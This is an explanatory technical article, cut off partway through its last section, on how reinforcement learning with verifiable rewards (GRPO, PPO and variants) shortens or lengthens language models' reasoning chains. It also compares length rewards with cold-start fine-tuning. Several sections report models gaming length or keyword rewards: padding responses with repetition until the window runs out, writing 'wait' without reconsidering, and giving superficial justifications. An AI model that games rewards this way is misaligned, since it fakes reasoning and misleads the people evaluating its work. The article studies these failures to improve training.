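# Penalising Short Reasoning Chains and Fine-Tuning on Long Ones to Strengthen Reasoning in Reinforcement-Trained Language Models

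## What chain-of-thought training is and what makes reasoning shallow

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) described it as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, and they obtained such chains purely by prompting, without changing the model. With eight worked examples in its prompt, PaLM 540B, a large Google model, reached the best score then reported on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Developers have since trained models to reason at length without examples in the prompt, mostly by two methods.

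Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses by raising the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the example. When the examples are reasoning traces (recorded chains of thought), the model learns to write similar ones. The traces often come from another, usually stronger, model, in which case the process is called distillation.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples answers, an automatic check finds which are correct, and training makes the successful responses more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models had relied on a reward model, a second network that estimates how good a response is, and *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known early use. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way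 with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward depended only on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response, not on the quality of the reasoning.

### One GRPO step, with numbers

DeepSeek used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and scores each against the others. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

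$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a maths question and two of them reach the right answer. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the mean is 0.25. The correct responses are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) ≈ 0.433. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each correct response and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

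The optimiser then changes the model's weights so that the two correct responses become more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, each in proportion to its advantage. DeepSeek's version also limits how far one update can shift a response's probability, and keeps the model close to a reference copy. If only one response had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

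GRPO with a correctness reward gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a correct response contains three dead ends, the tokens in those dead ends also get +1.73, and if a wrong response starts with the right idea, the tokens for that idea get −0.58. The method therefore can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a single response. It can favour good steps only by averaging over many responses, and only if those steps appear more often in the correct ones.

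If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) give the probability that a group is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering the question correctly and $G$ is the number of responses. At $p = 0.25$ with eight responses, this is about 10%. They put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. Some of these groups come from easy questions that the model answers correctly all eight times. The rest come from questions it cannot yet solve, where better reasoning would help most but a correctness reward gives no training signal.

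### Short reasoning and shallow reasoning

The length of a reasoning chain is its token count, and its depth is the amount of useful exploration, checking and correction it contains. Reasoning is shallow when it stops or moves on before exploring or checking enough to solve the problem. This can happen in a chain of any length, but a short chain is not necessarily shallow. For example, finding the length of a one-metre steel rod in centimetres takes only one line.

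In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models for wasted reasoning on easy questions and missing reasoning on hard ones. To find tasks where reasoning matters, they looked for those on which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored over ten percentage points higher with a chain of thought than a model more than a hundred times its size scored without one. Of 100 candidate reasoning tasks, 11 met this criterion, and the researchers added two mathematics competitions. On the resulting test, Qwen3-14B scored 14% with its reasoning mode off and 52.4% with it on. Selecting tasks this way guarantees some gap of this kind, so the result shows that such tasks exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

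On these tasks, short reasoning does tend to be shallow. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested methods for making reasoning more efficient, and accuracy on the hard tasks fell in five of six combinations of model and method. The largest drop was in Qwen3-8B, where a method called L1 cut the average response from 13,858 tokens to 4,867 and accuracy from 47.7% to 34.6%.

Among models that already reason at length, however, longer responses tended to be less accurate. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sampled 25 responses per question from eight model configurations on four mathematics and science benchmarks, sorted the responses into five bins by length, and found an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy. Hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this correlation does not show that extra tokens cause errors. For this reason,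 *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of puzzle-solving, treats token count mainly as a marker of difficulty. It also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between token count and its own measure of how efficiently a chain's steps lead to the answer.

One row of Chen and colleagues' results is an exception. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ran at its low effort setting, longer responses went with higher accuracy on three of the four benchmarks, with correlations of 0.50, 0.68 and 0.87. At the high setting, all four correlations were −0.75 or lower. The evidence is thin because each correlation uses only five bins, but the pattern is what one would expect if extra length helps a model that reasons briefly and is mostly a sign of trouble in one that already reasons for a long time.

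Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of the network's layers. It correlated with accuracy at 0.69 on average. It measures depth as computation per token, so a high score does not establish that the model explored or checked anything in its chain. Token counts are even harder to interpret for agents, where a model acts over many turns. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that a higher effort setting led to more reasoning within about the same number of turns on one benchmark, and to more turns on another.

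### Underthinking: long answers that give up on good ideas

The clearest early evidence of reasoning that is long and shallow at once dates from January 2025. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied two open models of the time, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They used another model to split each response into "thoughts", separate lines of attack on the problem, usually at words such as "alternatively". On the 2024 AIME, wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between thoughts 418% more often. Wang and colleagues called the habit of dropping promising lines too early *underthinking*. (*OptimalThinkingBench* uses the same word for too little reasoning on a hard task, which is a different failure.)

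Frequent switching might only mean that the model had no good idea to pursue. To separate the two explanations, Wang and colleagues had two judge models look at each thought, with the correct answer in hand, and rate whether it could lead there. Over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that a judge rated as correct. From this they built an underthinking score, the average share of a wrong response that comes *after* its first correct thought:

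$$\xi = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{c_1}{L_1} + \dots + \frac{c_N}{L_N}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, and $c_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If no thought is correct, $c_i$ equals $L_i$ and the response scores zero. In the paper's main example, QwQ had a workable approach by token 411, then went through 24 more thoughts and ended at token 7,681 with a guess, for a score of 1 − 411/7,681 ≈ 0.95.

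The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In Wang and colleagues' own validation, the judges caught 81.8% of incorrect thoughts and so passed about 18%. If those errors were independent, the judges would pass at least one thought in 87% of responses containing ten incorrect thoughts. Stronger evidence has to come from making the model stay with its ideas and testing whether it solves more problems.

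Wang and colleagues did this with a thought-switching penalty, which requires no retraining. As the model writes, the method subtracts 3 from the score of every switching word during the first 600 tokens of each thought, cutting the word's odds about twentyfold. QwQ's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, even though its switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response. Instructing DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea did not help (72.4%). Both models are now far behind the frontier, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

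Later methods try to distinguish bad switches from good ones. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each abandoned thought with a process reward model, which grades intermediate steps. If the score is high, the system rewinds to the point before the switch and inserts a prompt to explore the thought further. The paper reports large gains, such as from 63.3% to 73.3% for QwQ-32B on the 2025 AIME, and average response length on the 2024 AIME fell for four of the five models. These results call for some caution because the reward model adds outside judgement about which ideas are good, so the gains do not come from persistence alone. Also, all ten AIME scores with SmartSwitch are multiples of one thirtieth, as they would be if each model had attempted the 30 problems once, although the paper describes averages over 32 responses.

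Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, train the habit into the model instead. They take a thought that the model abandoned, suppress the switching words, and let the model continue to an answer. If the answer is right, they train the model to prefer that continuation to the original. Finishing a thought is a better test of it than asking a judge, although a model that could solve the question anyway would also pass. They also retested the 2025 switching penalty. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with the change in tokens in brackets.

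| Model | Unmodified | Switching penalty | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | 55.9% (−1.3%) | 57.3% (−30.0%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 82.0% (−1.2%) | 84.2% (−34.5%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7% | 80.9% (−0.1%) | 82.0% (−19.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | 84.9% (+0.8%) | 87.8% (−20.4%) |

The old penalty on switching thoughts helps a little on average, but it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the 2024 AIME from 62.1% to 58.3%. Suppressing every switch also blocks the ones a model needs. SteadyThought seems to avoid this problem. When Peng and colleagues started Qwen3-8B from a wrong first thought, it recovered 26.6% of the time after training, up from 23.5% before. The trained models reached more correct answers with fewer tokens, so a reward for length alone would be the wrong fix for a model that switches thoughts too often.

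### The two remedies

One remedy is to give short chains less reward, through either a length reward, which favours longer responses, or a short-chain penalty, which lowers the reward for responses below some length. The hypothesis is that exploring and checking take tokens, and that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen long chains that the model hardly ever samples. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) formalises this argument. The number of distinct states a chain can visit is at most its length, while the probability of sampling a chain of length $L$ is below $(1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$ for some constant $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, a chain of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance of being sampled, but if $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, the bound is about 95% and hardly restricts anything. The argument therefore suits models that tend to stop early. It also shows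 only that length is necessary for exploration, not that it is sufficient, and in the paper's baseline runs the share of distinct word sequences fell as responses grew. The paper's own reward penalises short answers only when they are wrong, and it also penalises repetition. An earlier length-dependent reward, in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), also treated right and wrong answers differently.

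The other remedy is to fine-tune the model on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, a stage known as a cold start. This changes what the model samples without changing the reward. The hypothesis is that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies habits a model already has, so the model must acquire them first. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) names four important habits: verification, backtracking, setting sub-goals and working backwards from the goal. Models that already show these habits gain from reinforcement learning, while models without them struggle to gain from the same training. Some cold starts have other purposes. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a brief one only to fix the format of responses, and DeepSeek added one to R1 largely because R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed languages.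 DeepSeek had skipped the stage for R1-Zero on the opposite hypothesis, that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model explores.

### What "length penalty" usually means

In this literature, "length penalty" usually means a penalty on *long* responses, the reverse of the first remedy. "Brevity penalty" is a clearer name for a penalty on short ones. For example, the length penalty in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies when a response is longer than the median correct response in its group, and is largest for the least useful steps. "Length reward" can also mislead, since the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) uses it for a reward that gives short, correct answers a higher score. Some methods favour neither short nor long responses. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026)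 compares three methods, two of which push chains to be shorter. The third, L1, sets a target length in the prompt and penalises responses that miss it in either direction.

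## How reinforcement learning changes reasoning length on its own

Training with a correctness reward often makes responses much shorter or much longer, even though the reward has no term for length. In GRPO, average length moves towards the length of the responses that score above their group's average. If the two correct responses in the worked example above have 4,000 tokens each and the six wrong ones have 10,000 each, the average length is 8,500 tokens. An update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{0.1A_i}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one lowers that average to about 8,230 tokens. If the correct responses had been the long ones, the same update would have raised the average.

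### Why responses get shorter

In practice, correct responses are usually the shorter ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, measured three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average response length in tokens on 500 competition problems from MATH and on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | MATH, correct | MATH, wrong | AIME, correct | AIME, wrong |
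|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,792 | 10,485 | 6,987 | 13,401 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,295 | 14,442 | 7,634 | 19,420 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3,619 | 10,720 | 8,059 | 14,696 |

Wrong responses were 1.8 to 4.4 times as long as correct ones. The pattern also appears in models that write short chains. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) found that responses from Microsoft's Phi-4 to a similar set of problems averaged 529 tokens when correct and 1,107 when wrong. On multiple-choice science questions, the averages were nearly the same (383 and 406).

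Chen and colleagues suspected that a model could learn from this gap that short responses score higher. But the averages overstate the pressure toward short responses, because part of the gap comes from hard questions, and GRPO compares responses only within a question. There is some sign of a gap within questions too, because when Chen and colleagues tried training only on questions whose correct responses were longer on average, they could use only a small portion of their samples. Some of the unused samples, though, must have come from groups that were all right or all wrong.

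The context window also pushes response length down. A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so the checker gives it zero even if its reasoning was sound. With a window of 8,000 tokens, a chain that would have reached the right answer at token 8,500 scores the same as a wrong one, and in the group above its advantage would be −0.58. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* describes the window as an implicit length penalty.

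Chen and colleagues removed this pressure in one experiment by excluding truncated responses from training. Responses grew, but less than under most of the other methods they tried, which suggests that truncation was not the main constraint on length. This also hurt accuracy, because more responses ran past the limit.

### The shallow exploration trap

Wang and colleagues, in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, call the rarity of long chains in a model's samples the shallow exploration trap. Their proof of the bound given earlier starts from the end token, the marker a model writes to finish a response. If the model gives this token probability $p_i$ at position $i$, a response of exactly $L$ tokens requires it to pass over the end token $L-1$ times and then choose it:

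$$P(L) = p_L \prod_{i=1}^{L-1} (1 - p_i) < (1-\epsilon)^{L-1}$$

The inequality holds if every $p_i$ is at least $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues argue that such an $\epsilon$ exists because a language model never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. This is true for a finite context window, but $\epsilon$ can be no larger than the smallest end-token probability anywhere, including in the middle of a word, where stopping would be absurd. That probability is probably far below 0.00001, and even at 0.00001 the bound hardly restricts anything.

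The lemma also describes a fixed model, whereas training changes the model. If a model has the same chance of stopping at every token and averages 500 tokens, it would reach 5,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts, which is too rare to learn from. But it would reach 1,000 tokens about 14% of the time, and if those responses were correct more often, training would raise the average length and make longer chains more common. The trap therefore also requires that moderately longer chains do not improve accuracy.

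Wang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B-Base. Under GRPO, length and accuracy levelled off together. Under GSPO, a variant that computes its update from the probability of the whole response instead of token by token, length kept growing slowly. They interpret both results as instances of the trap, but the two runs started from the same model, with the same chance of sampling a long chain, so the difference between them must come from the algorithm.

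Another of their results supports the same conclusion. Loosening GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability increased average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 43.6% to 49.9%, about level with GSPO's 49.4%. The lemma may explain why responses lengthen slowly in some models, but rare sampling cannot make responses shorter, because it only leaves the model without a training signal.

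### How the loss can favour long wrong answers

GRPO's loss (the quantity that the optimiser minimises) adds up a term for every token in a response and divides by the response's length. Two wrong responses, of 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, might both have an advantage of −0.58. Each token then gets a weight of −0.58 / 1,000 = −0.00058 in the short response and −0.000058 in the long one, a penalty ten times weaker. The signs reverse for correct responses, so the tokens of a short correct answer get the strongest reinforcement.

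Fatemi and colleagues attribute this argument to Liu and colleagues, whose *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by response length. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response also has more tokens to add up, so the total weight is −0.58 in both cases. They still expect wrong answers to lengthen responses, because a negative advantage lowers the probability of the end token at the point where the response stopped. This explanation is also incomplete, because the negative advantage also lowers the probability of every earlier token, and each of those continued the response instead of ending it.

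A simplified model makes it possible to add up these effects. Suppose the model stops with the same probability $h$ after every token, so that its average length is $1/h$, and training can adjust only $z$, the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) for stopping. For a response of length $L$,

$$\frac{d \log P(L)}{dz} = 1 - hL$$

If the average length is 5,500, this comes to +0.82 for the 1,000-token response and −0.82 for the 10,000-token one. Multiplying by the advantage of −0.58 gives −0.47 and +0.47, which would cancel out if they weren't divided by response length. Dividing by length changes them to −0.00047 and +0.000047, so the net effect is to make stopping less likely, and the model writes longer responses even though both answers were wrong.

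The same calculation extends to a whole group. Since the advantages sum to zero, the net push towards stopping is

$$\sum_i \frac{A_i}{L_i} \;\text{ with the division,}\qquad -h\sum_i A_i L_i \;\text{ without it.}$$

For the group with two correct responses of 4,000 tokens and six wrong ones of 10,000, both expressions are positive, so responses get shorter with or without division by length. Now suppose that three of the wrong responses have 1,000 tokens and three have 19,000. Their average is still 10,000, and responses still get shorter without the division, but with it the sum becomes −0.00096 and responses get longer. Dividing by length gives very short wrong answers a large influence, so it favours longer responses in a model that often stops too early. When a real model stops depends on what it has written so far, so this calculation is only a guide to whether responses will get longer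 or shorter.

Fatemi and colleagues find a similar bias in PPO, an older algorithm in which a second network estimates the expected reward at each token. Let $R$ be the final reward minus that network's last estimate, $T$ the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ a setting, often 0.95, that controls how far back from the end the reward has an effect. Their theorem makes the average loss proportional to

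$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error term. If $R$ is −0.5, this is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so a long wrong answer has a lower loss. The error term can be as large as $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ here limits how much the network's estimate changes from one token to the next. Even with $\epsilon$ at 0.001 it could reach 0.02 and swamp the effect. A lower loss for longer responses also does not prove that the optimiser will move towards them, since it adjusts token probabilities and not $T$ itself.

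Their experiment is more persuasive. They used PPO to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems it had failed to solve even with extensive sampling, so the reward was always −0.5. The responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. Since the model never solved a problem, the growth cannot have come from rewarding successful reasoning.

GRPO behaved differently on unsolvable problems. It had no advantages to learn from, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy still affected training. The shortest responses in each batch then became much shorter.

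### Runs in which the reasoning disappeared

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound, on about 40,000 multiple-choice questions about audio clips. They used GRPO, with 90% of the reward for the correct option and 10% for the right format. Response length held steady briefly, then fell to near zero by the end of the 400 training steps. Accuracy still rose from 65.2% to 75.2% on MMAU, a test covering speech, sound and music, and by smaller amounts on two other benchmarks.

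The missing reasoning may have had a cost. In one example, a man pretends to be Superman, his nephew corrects him, and he replies with thanks. Asked why he said this, the GRPO model answered in one line that he wanted to explain his imitation. A second model, which Yu and colleagues had also rewarded for the quality of its reasoning, worked through the dialogue and concluded that he had mistaken the correction for praise. That model scored 78.0% on MMAU and kept a stable length. Some of its advantage may come from the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the correct answers when it wrote the grading criteria. (The next section covers similar collapses in visual models.)

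Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, saw the same thing in a task with two possible answers. They gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had scored better on a benchmark. A prediction counted only if the model chose the same idea when the order was swapped, so guessing would score 25%. The untrained model, with its reasoning mode on, scored 25.3%.

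They then trained the model with DAPO, a GRPO variant that averages the loss over all tokens instead of within each response. Partway through, the model stopped writing reasoning, but accuracy still reached 72.7%. When they penalised responses under 600 characters and increased the penalty for diverging from the reference copy, the model only repeated three or four sentences before answering.

Another run began with a cold start and then used Dr. GRPO, which Mule and colleagues had chosen partly to avoid GRPO's length bias. Its reasoning got shorter during training and was often reduced to a superficial claim, such as that one idea was "more recent" when neither description contained a date. A DAPO run with the same cold start kept coherent reasoning. Both runs scored 71.4%, but on a test set that other researchers had built, the Dr. GRPO run scored 67.5% and the DAPO run 61.8%.

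These results only partly fit the calculation above. DAPO and Dr. GRPO both lack the per-response division that can favour growth, and chains shrank under both. But one DAPO run kept its reasoning, and the audio model lost its reasoning under ordinary GRPO, so the form of the loss does not determine the outcome by itself.

### Runs in which the reasoning grew

The best-known example of responses getting longer during training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy improved at the same time. Chen and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained STILL-3-Zero-32B from the Qwen2.5-32B base model on 90,000 mathematics questions without a cold start. Responses began at around 500 tokens and grew steadily, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 2.1% to 37.1%. Length and accuracy were both still rising when training ended.

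In one of their examples, the extra length contained both useful work and superficial checking. The question asks for the smallest positive $a$ for which all the roots of $x^3 + ax^2 + ax + 1$ are real. The base model wrote that −1 is not a root, which substitution shows is false for every value of $a$, and stopped without an answer. After training, the model gave the correct answer, 3, and then checked whether a smaller value was possible. But it abandoned one of the cases, saying that the case was too complex and that it already had a solution.

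Chen and colleagues also counted words associated with verification, reflection and correction, such as "double check" and "wait". The base model already used these words, and they became more common with training. Word counts are weak evidence of deeper reasoning, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

Reasoning chains can also grow until accuracy suffers. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports PPO runs on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both previously fine-tuned on long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the context window was 16,000 tokens. Both models lengthened their chains until many no longer fitted in the window, and accuracy then fell, in some iterations to almost zero. The models had already lost much of their accuracy by the time the share of responses over the limit levelled off. It did so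 before reaching 100%, which suggests that the zero scores for truncated responses eventually stopped the growth.

### Enlarging the context window in stages

Developers can let reasoning chains grow longer without rewarding length. Chen and colleagues started training STILL-3-Zero-32B with a window of 8,000 tokens and gradually extended it to 20,000. Early in training, base models tend to produce long repetition or gibberish, and a small window cuts this off before it uses much computing time. Despite the limit, the model learned to write longer responses.

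Enlarging the window raises the score only of responses that need the extra tokens to reach the right answer. A chain that gets there at token 12,000 scores zero in the smaller window and 1 in the larger one, but stretching a wrong answer to that length still scores zero. This is a safer incentive than rewarding every token, although the biases in the loss can still lengthen wrong answers.

Some evidence suggests that a window can be too large for the stage of training. *Demystifying* compared windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens with the same number of training samples, and the 8,000-token window gave the best accuracy. The paper attributes this to models needing more training before they can use a larger window. Those runs used a reward that varied with length, so the result may not carry over to a reward for correctness alone.

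In a different two-stage experiment, Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 8,192 tokens to about 12,000, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.8% to 56.3%. Their reward also penalised short wrong answers, and the second stage added training time, so it is unclear how much the higher limit contributed. To show that staging itself helps, an experiment would have to compare staged training with a run that used the same amount of compute and had the higher limit from the start.

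### What predicts growth or collapse

The runs differ most clearly in their tasks. Reasoning disappeared when the model chose among a few options and could do nearly as well by answering at once. In Mule and colleagues' study, a model fine-tuned to output only its choice scored 77.1% on the main test set, higher than any version that reasoned first. Reasoning grew on competition mathematics, where a model has to work out the answer and a very short chain seldom contains enough steps. This agrees with the calculation for GRPO, in which whether reasoning grows or shrinks depends on how length correlates with correctness *among responses to the same question*. A developer can measure this correlation before training by sampling several responses to each question and comparing the lengths of the right and wrong ones.

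The difficulty of the training questions also affects response length, at least under PPO. Fatemi and colleagues predict from their analysis that responses will lengthen when the model trains on questions it nearly always gets wrong, and shorten when it trains on questions it often gets right. They therefore propose training in two phases, first on hard problems to build ability, then on problems the model can solve at least occasionally to make its reasoning concise.

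Starting length is a less reliable guide to whether responses will grow. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B two different cold starts before reinforcement learning. After the first, it wrote about 1,150 tokens per response on MATH, and length then rose steadily along with accuracy. The second used traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the model started at about 5,080 tokens. Accuracy still improved, but length fluctuated and sometimes fell. The two models in *Demystifying* also started from long distilled traces, yet their responses grew until they hit the limit. The difference may come from the algorithm, the starting model or the training questions, and no experiment here separates these explanations.

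Training settings also affect how fast chains grow. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, length rose faster when every update used fresh samples from the current model, when they drew 64 responses per question instead of 8, and when they sampled at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. All three make the responses used in training more varied, so a longer chain that works is more likely to appear. Accuracy also improved, although too high a temperature can produce gibberish.

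When the prompt described in detail how to analyse, check and revise, the 7B model ended up writing shorter responses than it did with a simple prompt, with about the same accuracy.

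## Rewarding longer chains directly

The most direct way to lengthen a model's reasoning is to add its token count to the reward. Chen and colleagues, who had seen STILL-3-Zero-32B lengthen its reasoning without any such incentive, also tried this rule on a fine-tuned model:

$$R = C + \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $C$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the response, and $L_{\max}$ is the context window. The length term lies between 0 and 1. Correct responses therefore score between 1 and 2 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so a wrong response can't outscore a correct one by being longer.

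### How the rule ranks responses

GRPO compares each response's score with its group's average, so a wrong answer can get a positive advantage if it is long. Suppose the context window is 20,000 tokens. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens scores −0.95, and one of 19,000 tokens scores −0.05. If a group contains three of each, plus two correct responses of 4,000 tokens that score 1.2, the mean is −0.075 and the standard deviation is 0.833. The advantages are +1.53 for the correct responses, −1.05 for the short wrong ones and +0.03 for the long wrong ones. Training therefore makes the long wrong answers slightly more likely. With a correctness reward alone, all six wrong answers would have an advantage of −0.58.

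If the checker marks it wrong, a response that reaches the limit scores −1 + 1 = 0, which is more than any wrong answer that the model finishes. On a question it cannot solve, a model therefore gets the highest reward by writing until the window runs out.

When every response in a group is correct, only length determines the training signal. For example, if four correct responses have 2,000 tokens and four have 2,200, they score 1.10 and 1.11, with a standard deviation of 0.005 and advantages of −1 and +1. A group split evenly between right and wrong answers would have the same advantages under a correctness reward, so a difference of 200 tokens affects the model as strongly as the difference between right and wrong.

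Giving the length term a smaller weight does not solve this. If the weight falls to a hundredth, the differences and the standard deviation shrink together, so the advantages are still −1 and +1 (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that some implementations add to the denominator). The same happens when every response is wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups on Big-Math are unanimous, and the length term would determine the whole update in all of them. Dr. GRPO is an exception because it does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages in this example would be only ±0.005.

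### Five ways to encourage length

Chen and colleagues compared the length reward with four other methods:

- Question selection trains only on questions whose correct responses are longer, on average, than the wrong ones.
- Response selection looks at the longest correct response and the shortest wrong response to a question. If the correct one is longer, the model trains on those two.
- The keyword reward replaces $L/L_{\max}$ with $\min(A, 20)/20$, where $A$ is the number of times the response uses "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively".
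- Masking leaves truncated responses out of training, as described in the previous section.

All five methods made responses longer. The length reward had the largest effect, and masking had a fairly small one. Accuracy fell under every method except the keyword reward. Chen and colleagues attributed the drop to truncation, since fewer responses finished within the context window as they grew longer. They concluded that length results from successful training rather than causing it, and that it should come from the model's own exploration.

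The evidence has some gaps. Chen and colleagues present the results as training curves, which plot accuracy on the training questions and not on a separate test, and they do not name the model. Elsewhere in the paper they describe accuracy in some of these settings as stagnant, which is milder than a decline. If truncation explains the loss, the experiment does not show whether the reasoning in *finished* responses got better or worse.

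The keyword reward's better result is weak evidence that it deepened reasoning, because the reward may have done little harm simply by having little effect on training. In a window of 20,000 tokens, a model must write 5,000 more tokens to gain 0.25 from the length reward, but only five more keywords to gain as much from the keyword reward, which stops increasing at 20 keywords. If every response in a group already contains 20, the keyword term adds 1 to each score and cancels out, which leaves an ordinary correctness reward.

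Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, repeated the length reward with a limit of 3,072 tokens per response. By step 54, 52.9% of responses exceeded the limit, and accuracy had fallen severely. A larger limit would probably only have delayed the problem, since the reward rises with length up to the limit.

### A visual model that filled its window with repetition

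A length reward is tempting because small visual models can learn to answer with little or no reasoning. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, trained Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct with GRPO on questions about where objects are in a picture. Its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, rose from 55.6% to at least 63.6%, but its reasoning shrank to a generic sentence. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1*, report that a small video model sometimes learned to leave its reasoning section empty and give only the chosen option.

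Zhou and colleagues then added 0.001 to the reward for every token. A correct answer earned 1, so 500 extra tokens earned half as much. Responses grew much longer during training, but accuracy stayed about the same. In one example, the model had to say where a giraffe stood in relation to a person. It first described the scene, then listed positions the giraffe was not in, and continued until it reached the token limit.

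Longer reasoning may have been of little use on this task. In separate runs without the length reward, Zhou and colleagues froze either the vision encoder, which processes the image, or the language model. Accuracy reached 68.3% with the vision encoder frozen and 65.4% with the language model frozen, while responses stayed short and trivial. Since the model could improve this much without reasoning at length, the failure of the length reward here is weak evidence that it would fail on tasks such as competition mathematics.

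But results on other tasks are also discouraging. Wang and colleagues found that, on mathematics, a length reward alone made responses extremely long, while the share of distinct word sequences in them fell sharply. (The section on padding explains how this happens.) Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) found in *ToolRL* that length rewards can lower performance when a model is learning to use software tools.

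A reward can also favour length without counting tokens. Yu and colleagues graded their audio model's reasoning against written criteria and penalised long responses. When they removed the penalty, responses grew uncontrollably long, with no matching gain in accuracy.

A sudden incentive to write more can also destabilise a small model that does not yet write reasoning chains reliably. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes training runs that collapsed early for this reason and never recovered. The fix was to introduce the reward in two steps, with 0.5 for at least 100 tokens and 1.0 above a higher threshold. This reward is also capped at the second threshold.

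### Video-R1 and its length band

The main favourable result comes from a narrower rule. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to answer questions about videos, beginning with a cold start. During reinforcement learning, a response earned an extra 0.2 only if its answer was correct and its length was between 320 and 512 tokens.

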